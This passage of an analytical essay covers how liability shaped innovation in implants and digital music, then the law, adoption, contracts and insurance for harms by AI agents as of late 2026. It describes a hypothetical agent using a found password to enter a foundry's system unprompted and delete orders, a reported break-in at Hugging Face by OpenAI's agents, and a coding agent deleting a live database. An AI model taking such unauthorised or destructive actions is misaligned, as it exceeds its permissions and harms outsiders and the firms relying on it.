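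Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year. The figure is rough and does not fully count the injuries that bad implants would have caused. A University of Toronto institute and a Canadian government research council funded the study.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that only supply parts or raw materials for implants and lets them seek early dismissal of claims. American courts already gave such suppliers some protection, as DuPont's victories showed, but using it took years and millions of dollars. By 2016, suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won them all.

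Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. It did not rise above that level, so the patents missing from the 1990s seem to have been lost rather than delayed. The law may not be the only cause of the recovery, since device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities. Under the law, if another implant maker fails as Vitek did, its patients may have nobody left to sue.

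Greater liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a study of large American firms in the 1980s, which found that firms with higher liability insurance costs generally spent a larger share of their sales on research. In their earlier work, patenting of medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less need of safer equipment. Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical device firms and found that lawsuits reduced new product launches in the categories concerned but did not slow patenting. The sharp fall in implant patents came from lawsuits against suppliers that could easily leave the market.

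### Investors under copyright risk

Investors usually risk only the money they put into a company, but in April 2003 record companies sued Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had backed Napster, claiming that it controlled the service and knew about the copyright infringement. A lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (2003) to expect "an enormous amount of reluctance" to fund anything that might provoke such a suit. In July 2004 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against Hummer Winblad, two of its partners and the media company Bertelsmann, another investor in Napster (Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement*, 2004). The investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated total of at least $100 million (Lerner and Rafert's *Lost in the Clouds*, 2015).

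In *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), the law professor Michael Carrier reports on interviews with 31 founders and executives from technology companies, record companies and venture capital firms. He concludes that the Napster ruling turned digital music into a venture capital "wasteland". One interviewee called statutory damages "effectively infinite", and another recalled a threat that his children would not be able to afford college. Some companies designed services to comply with the ruling, but the record companies still shut those services down.

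Marks (2013), general counsel of the RIAA, replied to Carrier in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*. He objected that Carrier's evidence was anonymous and pointed out that the share of venture capital going to media and entertainment rose from 4.6 to 7.1 percent after the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005. Carrier answered that this category included sports facilities and television sets, and that he had asked all 31 people to check their quotations and 28 had replied.

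Carrier's interviews explain why investors would avoid digital music, but they cannot show how much investment the ruling deterred, because the technology boom was collapsing at the same time. Venture investment of all kinds fell by almost 90 percent between 2000 and 2002 (Lerner 2011, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*).

Cablevision, an American cable company, planned to let customers record television programmes on its own servers instead of a box at home. Television companies sued for copyright infringement and won in 2007, but an appeals court overturned the decision in August 2008. The appeals ruling reduced investors' risk and mattered to any company that stored customers' music or films online. Lerner, a Harvard economist, studied the ruling by comparing venture investment in American cloud computing companies with investment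 in European ones, which it did not cover.

| Average investment per quarter | Before the ruling (early 2006 to mid-2008) | After the ruling (to the end of 2010) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| European Union | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |

Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. The averages alone suggest a much smaller effect. If American investment had grown by 27 percent, as it did in Europe, it would have reached about $166 million a quarter, only about $180 million less than the actual total over the ten quarters. Lerner's larger figures come from statistical models, most of which allow for the financial crisis by using cloud computing's share of all venture investment. They imply that the ruling accounted for between 39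 and 70 percent of American cloud investment in the period, which is a large share to attribute to one court decision.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association paid for Lerner's study. The association's members included Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011), and such companies stood to gain from narrower copyright liability. Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse also helped to fund the version with Rafert. That version adds a useful check by finding that cloud investment in France and Germany fell relative to the rest of the EU after courts there ruled against similar recording services. Neither version estimates what the rulings cost the owners of films and music.

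### Who could refuse

File sharers were protected because there were too many of them to pursue, but when every claim goes to the same supplier, growth increases that supplier's legal exposure. If one in 10,000 implants leads to a lawsuit, a polymer supplier faces ten suits when its customers sell 100,000 implants and 100 when they sell a million. Patients seek out the supplier because it can pay damages.

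Lawsuits over digital music did more to stop people funding new music services than to stop people copying songs. The record companies held similar copyright claims against Napster's users and its investors. Any one user was unlikely to be sued, and millions kept copying. There were only a few investors, who had money and were easy to find, and they could invest in something else.

A refusal also stalls a technology only if the technology can't do without what is refused. Uber kept growing even though car insurers refused to cover paid driving in private cars, but an implant maker that could not get a suitable polymer could not make its implants.

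Wealthy companies don't always withdraw. IBM had far more to lose from SCO's lawsuit than any start-up did, but its Linux business was worth defending. DuPont gave up almost nothing by abandoning implants. A company's earnings from a technology, relative to its potential losses, seem to predict its behaviour better than its size does.

The known cases of liability stopping a technology are also a selected group. Reactor companies, vaccine makers and device manufacturers were organised enough to ask Congress for help, and much of the evidence that they needed it comes from the hearings and reports that followed. A music service that never found an investor had no trade association to speak for it, so the record probably understates how often small companies gave up.

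## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm: the law in December 2026

Patients with broken jaw implants could at least tell that DuPont had supplied the polymer and that it could afford to pay damages. A person harmed by an AI agent may not know which of several companies to sue, or whether any of them broke a legal duty.

Suppose a car-parts distributor uses an agent to reorder stock. A software company (the tool maker) sells the agent and runs it on a model that an AI company (the developer) trained. An employee of the distributor tells the agent to find brake discs as quickly as possible. The agent cannot see whether a small foundry has any, so it finds an old password online and, though nobody told it to, uses it to log in to the foundry's ordering system, where it accidentally deletes two weeks of orders. The foundry spends $100,000 on repairs and loses $300,000 in sales.

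### When an agent places an order

In a simpler case, the agent orders 5,000 discs from the foundry instead of 500, and the foundry wants the distributor to pay. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract without human review. The distributor therefore cannot refuse to pay merely because software placed the order, but it could argue that the agent had no authority to buy so many.

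If a human clerk had placed the order, a court would look at what the distributor had told the clerk to do (actual authority) and what it had led the foundry to believe the clerk could do (apparent authority). A foundry that had filled the clerk's large orders for months could reasonably rely on the next one. How this applies to software is less clear. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the answer for a consumer's agent to depend on what the consumer delegated, how they set up the agent and which confirmations it required, but calls these questions unsettled. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive one than expected.

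Contract law gives the foundry little help with the deleted orders, because it has no contract with the tool maker or the developer. A better route might be the rule that an employer pays for harm its staff cause at work, even if the employer was careful. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. If courts agreed, the foundry could collect from the distributor without proving that anyone was careless.

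### What courts have decided about AI output

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

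In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. It rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it stands. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of summaries and calculates that 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high, because not every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. But the ruling is a good example of a collective risk, because its reasoning applies to every summary.

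Neither decision settles the foundry's claim. Air Canada and Google were responsible for what their systems told the public, whereas the distributor's agent took an action that affected an outsider and ran on another company's model.

### Proving that someone was careless

In negligence, the foundry must show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care. One test American courts use compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the distributor could have restricted the agent to approved websites for $5,000 a year, which would have cut the yearly chance of a $400,000 accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would have prevented an average of $6,000 in harm a year, more than it cost, so skipping it was careless under this test.

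Real companies seldom have such figures for agents, and the industry has few established safety practices to judge them against. The defendants can also blame one another. The distributor could argue that it relied on the tool maker's assurances, and the tool maker could argue that the distributor gave the agent too much access. The developer could argue that it could not foresee how its customer's customer would use a general-purpose model. The employee has the least to fear, partly because the instruction was ordinary and partly because the employer has more money.

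The foundry must also prove that the carelessness caused its loss. Courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so if experts agree that proper testing by the tool maker would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing the accident, the foundry would get nothing. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice that lets a patient recover for a lost chance of a better outcome. The foundry would then receive 30 percent of $400,000, or $120,000.

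The foundry may not need to know exactly how the model worked to show fault. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court might also infer fault when an agent logs in with someone else's password, though it is less obvious which company would be at fault.

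Negligence also leaves some losses with the victim even when everyone takes reasonable care. The website restriction still leaves a 0.5 percent yearly chance of the accident, an expected loss of $2,000 a year for outsiders such as the foundry. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

### Is an agent a defective product?

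Under product liability, a seller can owe compensation without having been careless, but in the United States the strictest form applies to manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its intended design. Herbosch explains that courts would usually trace an AI system's harmful output to its training, and so treat it as a design defect. They would then ask whether the company could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. Herbosch proposes treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, so that the stricter rule would apply.

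The foundry would also need a court that applies product liability to software, which only some American courts do. Even then, its $300,000 in lost sales would be harder to recover than damage to a building, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The parties could dispute whether deleted records count as damaged property.

A court could instead impose strict liability if it found that running autonomous agents is unusually dangerous, as it might for a company that uses explosives. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would do so under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

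### When nobody meant to break in

If an employee of the distributor had used the stolen password on purpose, the foundry would have a strong claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. But the Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at the distributor intended to do that. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing in September 2026. Ohm agreed that an agent's acts are not independent of its creators, but thought hacking laws were poorly suited to holding the creators liable.

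*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". That may not be true of the foundry, which could still win a negligence claim. But it would have to prove carelessness, whereas against a human intruder it would only have to prove the intrusion.

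Two lawsuits are testing these rules. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" access to a computer. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST will have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the agents did not enter LASST's own computers.

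On 16 November California's attorney general also sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company's practices a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

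A clear victory for either claimant would still leave much of the foundry's problem unsolved, because OpenAI both built the model and ran the agents. No court needs to divide the blame among a deploying firm, a tool maker and a developer.

### Does the law need changing?

Herbosch thinks existing law should be adjusted rather than replaced. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, so they can usually prevent accidents most cheaply and spread the cost through their prices. Users should be liable for risks they understand, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. On this view, courts have dealt before with difficulties like the foundry's in proving fault and causation.

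That argument is strongest for agents that resemble ordinary products. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), covers existing and foreseeable systems built for particular tasks. An agent that finds a password and breaks into a system unprompted is harder to compare to a product, because a user cannot guard against behaviour that nobody warned about.

Jonathan Zittrain, Jordi Weinstock and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems with dogs, as Farrar (2026) describes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a riskier one under human control is like a pit bull. In both cases the owner pays. A dangerous system that nobody controls or answers for is like a wolf, and existing law may leave its victims with no one to sue. The distributor's agent is like the pit bull. It had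 an owner, so the foundry has someone to sue, and the dispute is over who pays and how much.

The agent would be harder to classify if several firms' agents had been involved, for example if the foundry's own sales agent had given the distributor's agent the password. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current law assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants lawmakers to require records that let investigators trace what each agent did.

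Stricter liability could also backfire. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that has studied a danger finds it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Patent law creates a similar problem, because a company that has read a patent risks triple damages if it infringes it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

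### American rules and proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Liability deters harm only if victims can win their lawsuits, and Weil disputes that they can.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, also sees no need for new laws yet. In September 2026 he rejected the idea that a company could blame its agent, comparing the agent to a tool that follows someone's instructions. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that Ferguson's predecessor, Lina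 Khan, says existing law already covers dangerous AI products.

Ferguson's comparison fits the distributor, which gave the instruction, better than the companies that supplied the tool. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. The agency cancelled the order in 2025.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the foundry sued there, none of the companies could blame the agent, but they could still deny that they were careless or that they caused the loss, or blame one another. The law does not give the foundry a new right to compensation. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024, which applies to breaches of its consumer-protection laws.

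Several proposals in Congress would change more.

| Measure | Status | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Law since 1 January 2026 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Bill, introduced in 2025 | Classes AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Bill, introduced in July 2026 and sent to a Senate committee | Gives consumers' agents access to online platforms, but leaves open when an agent binds its user and who bears its mistakes |
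| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Bill, announced in autumn 2026 | Makes operators and developers liable for hacking by their agents |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Draft, October 2026 | Makes developers liable even if they took reasonable care |

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether software is a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill mainly as a response to chatbots that harmed children, so it is less certain to help a business with financial losses.

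Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the Hawley–Murphy bill would impose both criminal and civil liability. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill's two tests. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The distributor had no such knowledge and would probably not be liable. The foundry would have a better claim against whichever company counted as the agent's developer, which could be the tool maker, the model's developer or both.

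Lori Trahan's draft would help the foundry most, because the foundry would not have to prove carelessness. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It looks unlikely to pass Congress, where even Hawley's milder position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

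### The European directives

The law is more settled in Europe, though mainly for claims by individuals. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent already on sale by then may fall under the old rules. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

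The directive also makes it easier to choose a defendant. If an agent's mistake started a machine that injured a foundry worker, the worker could claim the full amount from the tool maker, or from the model's developer if the model was the defective part. Those companies could then argue between themselves over who bears the loss. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

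The foundry would get nothing under this directive, which compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property and data. A business must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would also have helped businesses. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The foundry would still have had to prove the fault, but not its link to the output, which is the hardest part to trace inside a model. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

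### Which questions are settled

| Question | Where there is an answer | Where it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company blame its AI for acting on its own? | No in California, and in Utah for consumer-protection breaches; a tribunal in British Columbia also rejected the argument | Largely untested elsewhere |
| Is a company liable for what its AI tells the public? | Yes in the Air Canada and Google decisions | Whether other courts will follow them |
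| Can software form a contract? | Yes in nearly every US state | When a mistaken or excessive order binds the user |
| Is AI software a product? | Yes in the European Union, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | US courts differ, and the AI LEAD Act is only a bill |
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | Not individuals who claim under the EU directive | Probably yes in the United States, and usually for businesses in Europe |
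| Is anyone liable under hacking law if no human intended the break-in? | Nowhere clearly | The LASST suit in California and the Hawley–Murphy bill |
| How do the deploying firm, tool maker and developer share the bill? | An individual can claim in full from any company liable under the EU directive | Most other claims, unless the companies' contracts divide the cost |

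## AI agents in use: adoption, losses, contracts and insurance

Companies are using AI agents before anyone has settled who pays for the agents' mistakes. It is hard to say how many, because some surveys count any use of AI and others count agents still being tested.

### How many firms use agents

Official surveys cover businesses of every size, but most ask about AI in general rather than agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, found that 57 percent of businesses with AI used it in only one to three functions, such as marketing or IT. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take any over.

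Canadian figures come closer to a count of agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) finds that 19.2 percent of businesses had used AI in the previous year, up from 6.1 percent two years earlier. Of those, 28.2 percent used "virtual agents or chat bots", or about 5 percent of all Canadian businesses. But that category includes both chat windows on shop websites and agents that place orders. The share of all businesses using systems that make decisions with AI grew from about 0.7 to 2.6 percent in a year.

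The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35 percent of UK businesses with ten or more staff used AI, but only a tenth of those used it extensively. Meanwhile, 55 percent of employees said they used AI for work or education. Some of them probably use tools their employer hasn't approved, and the employer could still be liable for the results.

Surveys of large companies give much higher figures. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40 percent of respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, the stage after experiments and pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. Companies that scale agents usually do so in only a few parts of the business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which covers the same survey,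 reports that no more than 12 percent of respondents were scaling agents in any single function, and 3 percent were in manufacturing.

Adoption figures depend heavily on how the question is worded, and also on who answers it. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents to a survey by Genpact, which sells AI services, had agents in production, but only 20 percent used them broadly and consistently. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts AI use in the United States at about 18 percent of firms but 41 percent of individuals at work, and a survey of senior executives that ONS cites puts it at 78 percent of firms.

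Therefore, probably fewer than 10 percent of all businesses use agents routinely so far, while perhaps two in five very large companies rely on them somewhere. The large companies matter disproportionately for liability because one of them can run agents that deal with millions of customers.

Organisations that use agents do not always let them act unsupervised. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 percent let agents change live systems after automated checks without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56 percent. Companies may have been reacting to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But a 19-point fall in a month is large for any survey, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of it.

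### What firms say about liability

Unclear liability is seldom the most common reason businesses give for not using AI. In 2025 Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked businesses that had considered AI why they did not use it. According to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), 70 percent cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent unclear legal consequences and 53 percent worries about data protection. Only 11.1 percent of all EU businesses were in this group, so about 6 percent of all EU businesses had considered AI and cited unclear law. Euronews (2026) uses a different base and gives 7.5 percent.

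Canadian businesses most often named cybersecurity or privacy (13.4 percent) and cost (10.6 percent) as barriers. In the UK, 41 percent of businesses with ten or more staff reported no barrier, and ONS found that businesses cited regulation less often than expertise or cost. None of these surveys measures fear of liability exactly, because "regulation" or "legal consequences" could mean data protection law as easily as the risk of a lawsuit.

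Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in American journalism, law, medicine and the public sector about their reasons for using or not using AI tools that their organisations already provided. They grouped the answers into four factors: the person's own background, their view of the model, the consequences for that person, and the effects on others. Liability is part of the third factor, and the interviews don't establish which factor matters most. One doctor did not want software to tell him what to do "unless they're going to take the liability away". Another interviewee said the blame could fall on the AI, the company or programmer that made it, the hospital that bought it or the doctor.

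Journalists and lawyers used AI to search large sets of documents, but doctors rarely used it to search patients' histories. A journalist who makes a mistake in such a search risks a mild reprimand, while a doctor risks a malpractice suit. Lawyers also face serious consequences but used the tools anyway, partly because they make the work cheaper for clients. Doctors had another reason to hold back, since they already had well-tested ways of judging risk. The interviews included six people from medicine and two from law, which is enough to suggest that liability matters but not to show how much.

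The sectors most concerned about AI are often the ones that use it most, so citing a barrier does not mean a business has avoided AI. In Canada, information and cultural businesses had the highest rate of AI use, at 42.3 percent, and were also the most likely to cite security or privacy (30.9 percent) and regulation (21.9 percent) as barriers. Businesses with 100 or more employees used AI more than those with fewer than five, and were more than twice as likely to report security or privacy concerns. Businesses may discover the risks by using AI, or those that use it most may handle more sensitive data and also gain more from it.

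AI users report concerns while their use grows. Linux users, by contrast, told surveys that SCO's claim would not change their plans, but downloads then fell.

In McKinsey's survey, small firms are well behind large ones in adopting agents, and official statistics also show the largest businesses using AI more than average. This is evidence against the idea that companies adopt agents mainly because they could not be made to pay for the harm, since small firms with few assets would then be ahead. It does not prove that large companies have judged the risk correctly, because they also have more staff and money for new technology. Some small firms may still be taking risks because they could not pay damages. In the UK, among firms using AI, 17 percent of those with fewer than ten staff used it extensively, compared with 9 percent of the largest.

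### Losses so far

In 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion first disrupted PocketOS and its customers. Any claim PocketOS has against its suppliers depends largely on the terms it accepted when it signed up.

Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July, but it still had to deal with the intrusion. A win for the non-profit or the state of California in their lawsuits against OpenAI would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face. Without a private settlement, it would have to bring its own claim.

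Lawsuits over AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by a large insurance broker cited in Carrier Management. Most concern copyright, privacy, discrimination or what companies told their shareholders about AI, and few concern agents. The data come from Testudo, which sells insurance against AI lawsuits and so has an interest in the trend.

### What contracts leave with the adopter

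Contracts for business software commonly cap the supplier's total liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The car-parts distributor whose agent deleted a foundry's orders, causing a $400,000 loss, might pay the tool maker $24,000 a year under such a contract. If a court orders it to pay the foundry in full, the distributor can recover at most $24,000 from the tool maker and must cover the other $376,000 itself.

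It may not recover even that, because such contracts usually also exclude lost profits and any promise that the software will be accurate or suitable for the customer's purpose. The tool maker has probably accepted similar terms from the model's developer, so even if it were willing to share the loss, it could pass little of it on.

The foundry never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind it. It can sue the tool maker for the whole $400,000 if it can prove carelessness. But some contracts require the customer to cover the supplier's losses when the customer's use of the tool leads to a claim. In that case, the tool maker could pay the foundry and recover the money from the distributor.

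Copyright is the main exception. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over what its AI assistants produced, and to pay any damages. Google and OpenAI made similar promises the same year. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who left its safety filters on and did not set out to infringe.

Suppliers probably offered copyright indemnities because a copyright claim usually depends on how they trained the model, which they control and their customers cannot inspect. An agent's actions, by contrast, also depend on the passwords and permissions the customer gives it. But if a court ruled that a widely used model copies protected work, its supplier would owe every customer at once, and each indemnity would be worth only as much as the supplier could then pay.

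An indemnity can also protect the firm but not the person who used the tool. One interviewee told Yu and Talwalkar that some AI vendors compensate law firms for losses from chatbot errors, but that the lawyer is still solely responsible to the client.

Adopters can also break a contract without noticing. According to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, most construction contracts require the contractor to carry general liability insurance and do not mention AI. If the insurer excludes AI from the policy, the contractor may be uninsured and in breach of its contract with the building's owner, even though its work has not changed.

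### Why one error at many firms is hard to insure

An insurer that sells $2 million of cover for $10,000 a year expects the annual chance of a full payout to be below 0.5 percent. Premiums are therefore useful estimates of risk, because the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low. Refusals are harder to interpret, because an insurer can turn down a risk that is small on average.

If one insurer covers all thousand firms described at the start and their losses are independent, its yearly payouts exceed $21 million less than once in a thousand years. If one ruling or one faulty model would cause all the losses, the average cost is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once, so it needs nearly fifty times as much in reserve.

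Insurers give this reason themselves. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that inspects goods on a production line. A tired human inspector might let through one bad item, but the camera could pass a whole defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent" cover. Insurers had the same problem with hacking. Businesses successfully claimed for cyberattacks under policies that did not exclude them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers then wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber insurance.

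The same process has begun for AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability policies follow. In January 2026, it introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to a policy.

| Form | What it removes | A claim it could defeat |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from general liability policies | An AI tool picks the wrong brake part and a driver is hurt |
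| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, from general liability policies | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from cover for products and completed work | A wall collapses after the builder used AI to design it |

Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI broadly. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including code, which clearly covers agents built on language models. The exclusions apply to any harm "arising out of" generative AI, however small its part in the work. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains that a contractor who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover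 for a later claim on the whole project.

Even so, the three forms would make little difference to the foundry. Standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property and generally do not cover purely financial losses, so the distributor's policy would probably not have paid for deleted orders anyway. The forms matter more when an agent's mistake causes a physical accident.

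The important policies for financial losses are cyber insurance and errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies and for policies that protect directors. It excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so a company could lose cover because of what its supplier's agent did. PYMNTS reports that insurers are also trying to cap AI losses under cyber policies.

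### How far the exclusions have spread

The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks. AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims involving generative AI to increase. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed to use ISO's exclusion forms or their own versions.

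Several articles state that regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. PYMNTS attributes the figure to an article in The Information, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. According to PYMNTS, it covers requests by Berkshire, Chubb and Travelers, not the whole industry. The figure also doesn't show how many customers have lost cover, since approval only allows an insurer to add the clause.

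The broadest count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By 31 July 2026 it had found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 of them were in force. These records count filings rather than policies, so the headline of Rosanes's later article is wrong to call them "thousands of CGL policies". An insurer that files one form in 49 states creates at least 49 records and may never attach the form to a policy. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

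Before the forms took effect, a founder of Testudo, who was selling a replacement for the cover they remove, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately. Insurers adopted them more slowly than he predicted. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September 2026 that most insurers' wording still did not address AI.

Some insurers have reasons to leave their policies silent on AI. A broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every customer uses some AI, and competitors can charge extra to keep the cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have their own reasons to dislike exclusions, since they must explain the gaps to their customers.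 No leading case has yet shown how courts will read the new wording. For now, a company whose policy doesn't mention AI can reasonably argue that it is covered, and one with an exclusion can still dispute whether its loss arose out of AI.

### Policies that cover AI

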